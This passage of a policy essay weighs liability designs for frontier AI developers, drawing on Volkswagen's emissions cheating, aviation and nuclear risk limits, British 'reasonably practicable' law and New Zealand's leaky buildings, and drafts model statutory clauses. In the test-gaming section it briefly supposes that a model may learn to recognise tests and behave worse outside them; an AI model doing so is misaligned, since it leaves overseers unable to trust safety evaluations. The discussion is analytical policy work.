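1. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does.
2. A duty that specifies the outcome lets them use that knowledge to choose the means.
3. Therefore the law should specify the outcome.

American governments of both parties have accepted this reasoning in other industries. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Cary Coglianese, recalls that President Clinton told agencies to "specify performance objectives" and that Presidents Bush and Obama took a similar view. A limit on car exhaust, for example, lets a manufacturer meet it by adjusting the engine, making the car lighter or fitting a pollution control device. The Mercatus Center, which is generally sceptical of regulation, agrees that well-designed performance standards are often more effective and efficient than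 rules that prescribe a design.

Developers know the most about their own training data and safeguards, but they do not always know what their models will do, as the 2026 test incidents showed. The argument also has a gap, because a duty of reasonable care lets developers choose the means too. It defeats the case for a law that prescribes particular safeguards in detail, but not the case for duties of conduct in general.

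The best reply is that a duty of care still pushes developers towards methods that a court will recognise. A company with an unusual but better safeguard may worry that a judge will ask why it did not use the ordinary one. Under a duty of result, the company can use any method that works, but regulators must be able to tell whether it has worked. New Zealand's flexible building rules, another of Coglianese's examples, contributed to a crisis that left up to nearly 90,000 buildings leaking and mouldy.

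### A product can pass the test without being safe

1. Regulators usually enforce a duty of result by measuring the result with a test.
2. Companies can often improve the test score more cheaply than they can improve safety.
3. Therefore a duty of result may produce good scores instead of safe products.

Volkswagen is the best-known example. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that the company's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. When they realised they could not meet the limits with cars that enough people would buy, they wrote software to cheat the tests. It turned the emission controls fully on when it recognised the published driving pattern that laboratories used. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. In 2014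 the engineers improved the software so it could also detect a test from the steering wheel's angle.

Volkswagen's cheating lasted for years. West Virginia University researchers tested cars on the road and published the discrepancy in 2014, but the company misled regulators for another 18 months. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, it had sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States. Its penalties of $4.3 billion and settlements worth $15.7 billion came to about $34,000 per car. Penalties that large should discourage cheating, but only if companies expect to be caught.

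Companies can also pass a flawed test without cheating. American airbags once had to protect crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Airbags that met this standard killed some children and smaller adults in minor accidents, until regulators added dummies of other sizes. An AI model that passed a safety test in English might similarly give dangerous answers in another language.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the cheating software and lie about it. A frontier model may learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a law against deliberate cheating would not be enough. Keeping the test's contents secret would help less than it would with cars, because the model might recognise the test from its general setting.

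Supporters of duties of result can reply that measurement can be improved. As part of its settlement, Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road with portable equipment. An AI regulator could similarly examine samples of a model's real work, with safeguards for users' privacy. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who compared the Volkswagen case with an earlier dispute over diesel lorries, accept that such rules can work if regulators keep looking for evasion. A duty attached to the catastrophe is also harder to game, since a company cannot easily hide a blackout, but it applies only after the harm. A duty of care has an advantage here, because a developer that knows its model behaves worse outside the test is careless if it releases the model anyway, whatever its score.

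### Facts, values and kinds of harm

Research could settle some of these disagreements, such as whether required planning reduces accidents at AI companies or whether test scores predict behaviour in use. It cannot settle whether a careful company should be held responsible for harm caused by bad luck, or how much risk people may impose on strangers. Several premises also hold only for some harms.

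| Argument | Empirical premises | Moral premises | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can owe what they cannot ensure | Developers cannot ensure safety after release | The law should not require what people cannot ensure | Harms the developer had no chance to avoid once the duty applied |
| Blame should not depend on luck | Outcomes depend partly on outsiders | Blame requires control, and breach requires blame | Misuse by strangers more than a model's own actions; punishment more than compensation |
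| The duty comes too late | Distant penalties have little influence | A safety duty should guide or punish effectively | Harms too large for any company to pay for |
| A guarantee is a ban | Developers would stop releasing models | Legislatures should ban things openly | Harms that nobody can rule out, when penalties are severe |
| A whole industry can be careless | Developers share bad habits that courts cannot detect | The law may demand more than the industry does | Dangers that few outsiders understand |
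| Companies comply on paper | Required steps often fail to reduce risk | None that is much disputed | Rare harms, which give little feedback |
| The people at risk did not consent | They cannot protect themselves | Those who impose such risks must answer for the harm | Bystanders more than customers |
| Nobody can undo the harm | Waiting would bring useful information | Permanent losses justify extra caution | Mass deaths, but not most property damage |
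| The developer knows most | Developers know more than regulators, who can still measure the result | None that is much disputed | Frequent failures that regulators can count |
| Products can pass without being safe | Improving a score is cheaper than improving safety | None that is much disputed | Results that regulators measure with predictable tests |

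## Duties that combine conduct and result

Regulators of food, aircraft, nuclear power and workplaces have long combined duties of conduct with duties of result. Their rules suggest five designs for frontier AI. The numbers in the model clauses below are only examples.

### Strict steps and a duty of care

A law can impose duties of result for the steps a developer controls, such as running a test or securing model weights, and require only reasonable care to prevent harm.

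Food safety rules are the closest precedent. American inspectors used to check meat by looking at and smelling carcasses, which rarely revealed bacteria. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the system that the US Department of Agriculture introduced in 1996. Each company identifies the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. If production goes outside the limit, the company must correct the cause and keep contaminated food off the market, and a sincere attempt to do so is not enough. Research cited in *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) found that illnesses fell after the United States adopted food safety rules of this type.

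A frontier developer's control points might include tests before release, access to the weights and the monitoring of users. If the monitoring failed, the developer would have to suspend the model until it worked again. A clause could read:

> A frontier developer must run the listed tests before release, report serious incidents within 72 hours, secure its model weights to the listed standard, and suspend any model that crosses a listed danger threshold. It must also take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Completing the listed steps does not by itself prove reasonable care.

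The main objection is that developers will concentrate on the list and neglect dangers that are not on it. Before the 2026 test incidents, for example, a list would probably not have included hacking exercises that showed signs of both simulation and reality. The duty of care is meant to cover such gaps. Without the clause's last sentence, a court might treat a completed list as sufficient, however obvious the missing precaution.

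### A tolerated level of risk

A law can limit the probability of a catastrophe instead of requiring that none ever happen. American aviation rules do this for aircraft systems by requiring that a catastrophic failure, which usually means losing the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, interprets this as an average chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

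The figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the risk from every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed an airliner had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of that limit. A legislature could divide a limit for AI in the same way. If it tolerated a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from all frontier models together and expected 20 models to be in use, each could have a yearly limit of one in 200,000.

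To show compliance, an aircraft manufacturer traces the combinations of failures that could cause a catastrophe and estimates their probability. The design must normally also ensure that no single failure can cause one, and even an estimate below one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA if experience shows that the failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers may rely on a controlled development process to reduce design errors. Aviation's best-known duty of result therefore depends partly on evidence about conduct.

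A crash does not by itself prove a breach either. If all aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours in total, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour has about a 5% chance of happening at least once.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its limits by comparison with other risks. Its advisory committee proposed trial numbers in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, and described setting such criteria as a mainly social and political task. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission adopted its final goals in 1986. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living near a plant, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer. The commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether its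 regulations are adequate, and they are not the sole basis for licensing a plant.

Copying the nuclear limit for accidental deaths would produce a lenient rule for AI. The limit is 0.1% of the average American's annual risk of dying in an accident, so if that risk is one in 2,000, the limit is one in two million. Only people near a reactor face its highest risk, but an AI catastrophe could affect all 340 million Americans. Applied to all of them, the limit would allow 170 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1.7% annual chance of killing 10,000 people. Limiting the probability of the catastrophe itself would avoid this problem.

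Researchers have proposed limits for AI too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises companies and governments to consult widely when setting them and to leave a safety margin for uncertain estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company relied on vague terms such as "acceptable". The paper says developers should state the maximum risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

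*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers usually set thresholds for a model's capabilities in place of thresholds for the likelihood and severity of harm. Many also assess only the "marginal risk" that a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each developer used the latest rival model as its baseline and accepted a 10% increase in risk, ten successive releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

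A numerical limit could lead to this clause:

> A frontier developer must not release a model until the regulator has accepted evidence that the model's yearly chance of contributing to catastrophic harm is below one in 200,000. If nobody can estimate the probability of a danger, the developer must install the safeguards the regulator specifies.

The strongest objection is that nobody can yet measure such a probability for a frontier model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts AI tests with car crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes, so they can infer that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand a slower one. No comparable theory connects a model's test score with its behaviour outside the test. Deliberate misuse is especially hard to quantify. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

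The clause's second sentence follows the FAA's approach to a similar problem. The FAA could not define the probability of every way an evacuation might unfold, so for some emergency equipment it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The approach is reasonable, but for now it would apply to most catastrophic misuse, so few cases would depend on the number.

### Reducing risk until more would cost too much

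British safety law requires an employer to keep reducing a risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. It sets no single numerical limit on risk. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* explains that his widow sued and the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive.

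The Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of mine roadways secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the mine owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. The Court of Appeal said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner has a defence if there is "a gross disproportion between them" and the risk is insignificant compared with that burden.

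The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses the same phrase and the same burden of proof for employers' duties to workers and the public. An employer can commit an offence by exposing people to a risk, even if nobody is hurt. The European Commission challenged the Act without success.

The British test can require more than ordinary negligence law. Suppose a safeguard costs $250 million and reduces expected damage by $100 million. The Hand formula would not require it, because the cost is greater than the benefit. The British test would require it if a court considered costs of up to three times the benefit proportionate.

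It is less clear how much the word "gross" matters in practice. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that the regulator relies on *Edwards* even though it was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 Act. A contributor to *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a discussion on a forum for safety professionals, adds that companies usually follow industry practice and official guidance without making complex calculations. That works better in mining than in frontier AI, where accepted practice is still changing. A legislature could avoid some of the uncertainty by defining the multiple itself:

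> A frontier developer must reduce, so far as is reasonably practicable, the risk that its models contribute to catastrophic harm. If anyone identifies a further precaution, the developer must adopt it or prove that it would cost more than three times the expected harm it would prevent.

Critics could reply that developers cannot do this calculation without knowing how much a safeguard reduces the risk. But the developer has the burden of proof, so uncertainty favours adopting the safeguard. That could force developers to adopt every expensive, untested safeguard, so a regulator would need to publish guidance on which safeguards deserve serious consideration.

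The test may also be too lenient about whether to release a model at all. If withholding a model would sacrifice $5 billion in profit and prevent $1 billion in expected harm, the cost is five times the benefit, so the developer could release it under this clause. Yet the people who bear the risk might get none of the profit. A separate limit on total risk would prevent such a release.

### Managing risk and measuring results

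Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a company's work they target. Management-based rules require a company to plan how it will control risks, technology-based rules prescribe what it does, and performance-based rules specify what it must achieve. They find that management-based rules can work well when companies differ greatly and regulators have difficulty measuring results.

Chemical plants meet both conditions. After an accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began work on rules they adopted in 1992. The rules require companies to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures to reduce the risks and make sure that employees follow them. Aviation combines management duties with its numerical target. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended requirements for such systems to more aircraft manufacturers and operators.

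Coglianese and Crum recommend this approach for AI because models have so many uses and change so quickly. They compare it to a leash, which allows movement but needs someone to hold it, whereas a guardrail works only along a known road. One of their examples is a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more nighttime tests.

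Coglianese and Crum's argument is stronger for AI as a whole than for frontier developers, which are few and use similar methods. But their approach still suits these companies because catastrophic risk is hard to measure. Coglianese and Crum also accept performance tests for narrow systems, such as AI-assisted brakes, and specific rules for well-understood dangers.

A law that specifies results can fail if inspectors do not check those results well, as happened with New Zealand's leaky buildings. In the early 1990s the country replaced detailed construction rules with a performance-based code. Builders could use new methods if they showed that the building would meet the code, and private certifiers could compete with local councils to approve the work. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes the Mediterranean-style houses that became popular soon afterwards. Many had no eaves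 to keep rain off the walls and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain away. From 1995, builders often used untreated timber, which rotted quickly once wet.

*Weathertight homes*, by MBIE, the government ministry responsible for building, reports a consensus estimate of 42,000 affected buildings and a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion. It also lists a building boom and the loss of apprenticeship training among the causes. Many builders had gone out of business or could not be found by the time owners sued, so councils often had to pay. The government later offered to share the cost of repairs.

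Defenders of performance rules argue that inspectors failed to enforce a sound code. According to an article in Building Today, a trade magazine, not one leaky building complied with it. That defence shows the required result was sensible, but a duty of result is of little use if thousands of companies can break it for years before anyone notices. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* lists weak feedback from local authorities among the causes. The political scientist Peter May, whom Layton cites, thought that leaks would also have occurred under the old rules but that officials would probably have caught the problem before it became a crisis.

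The NZ$11.3 billion figure also overstates the cost of changing the rules. Layton converts it to 1991 prices, discounts future repairs and removes losses that would have happened anyway. After these and some smaller adjustments, about NZ$1.4 billion remains. If greater freedom to innovate had made building 1.8% more productive, the gains would have covered that amount, not counting harm to residents' health. When New Zealand replaced the system in 2004, it kept performance-based rules but made them more conservative, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

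A management duty for frontier developers could read:

A frontier developer must keep a written plan that identifies the ways its models could contribute to catastrophic harm, the safeguards against each, and the findings that would stop a release. It must follow the plan, test whether the safeguards work, and revise the plan after every serious incident. An independent auditor must have access to all relevant evidence and report to the regulator.

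Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that the main objection is that companies may "go through the motions" by producing plans without taking them seriously. They reply that regulators or other outsiders must audit the work. Audits are necessary but may not be enough, since councils and private certifiers in New Zealand inspected buildings that later leaked. An auditor of an AI company would need to test the safeguards as well as read the plan.

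### Duties that tighten as the danger grows

A law can also impose stricter duties on more dangerous models. In aviation, the permitted probability of a failure falls as its consequences become worse. FAA guidance limits the probability per flight hour to about one in 100,000 for a failure that causes passengers physical distress, about one in ten million for a failure that could kill a few people, and one in a billion for a catastrophic failure.

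A legislature could use a similar scale for AI. Suppose it tolerated a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an incident that kills ten people. To keep expected deaths constant, it would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an incident that kills 10,000. If it instead made the limit 100 times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths, it would allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of the larger incident. The stricter scale would reflect the view that one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with ten deaths each.

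The kind of duty can change too. Coglianese and Crum suggest closer monitoring, more disclosure or approval of a company's safety plan when a system could do more harm or has a bad record. Developers' own policies already require stronger safeguards at higher levels of capability. A statute could go further by changing who must prove care and whether care is an excuse:

> At Level 1, a frontier developer must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. At Level 2, which applies if a model could substantially help an expert cause such harm, the developer must also prove that it took reasonable care. At Level 3, which applies if a model could enable a novice to cause such harm, or could cause it without human direction, the developer must prevent that harm unless an external cause makes this impossible. The regulator must assign a level before release and choose the higher one if in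 doubt.

One objection to this design is that capability is not the same as risk. A model with modest abilities and no safeguards may be more dangerous than a stronger one that only a few trusted customers can use. One reply is that the level determines how strict the duty is, and the safeguards determine how likely the developer is to meet it. The regulator can also raise the level when a developer removes safeguards or releases the weights.

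Developers would have an incentive to make a model look weak in tests so that it was assigned a lower level. Choosing the higher level in doubtful cases reduces that incentive, because poor tests would then lead to a higher level. Fixed boundaries will still produce some arbitrary results, since two nearly identical models could fall on different sides.

### The four cases under each design

The table applies the model clauses to the earlier example of a careful developer and a careless one that skips its safety tests. It assumes that the careful developer also completes any required paperwork and approvals.

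| Design | Careful, no harm | Careful, harm | Careless, no harm | Careless, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict steps and care | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Tolerated risk | Kept | Kept if the evidence was honest, but the regulator may reconsider its approval | Broken, because the developer released the model without approval | Broken |
| Reasonable practicability | Kept if the developer can justify leaving out further precautions | Kept on the same condition | Broken, unless the missing precautions were grossly disproportionate | Broken, with the same exception |
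| Management system | Kept | Kept, but the developer must revise its plan | Broken | Broken |
| Tightening duties, levels 1 and 2 | Kept | Kept, but at level 2 the developer must prove its care | Broken | Broken |
| Tightening duties, level 3 | Kept | Broken, unless there was an external cause | Kept if level 3 replaces the duty of care; broken if it adds to it | Broken, unless there was an external cause and no separate duty of care |

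The last row points to a drafting mistake that a legislature could easily make, which is to let level 3 replace the duty of care. A careless developer with the most dangerous kind of model would then not be in breach until a catastrophe happened. The statute should therefore state that each level adds to the duties below it. With that rule, a careless developer would be in breach from the day of release at every level, and at level 3 even a careful one would be liable for the harm if a catastrophe happened.
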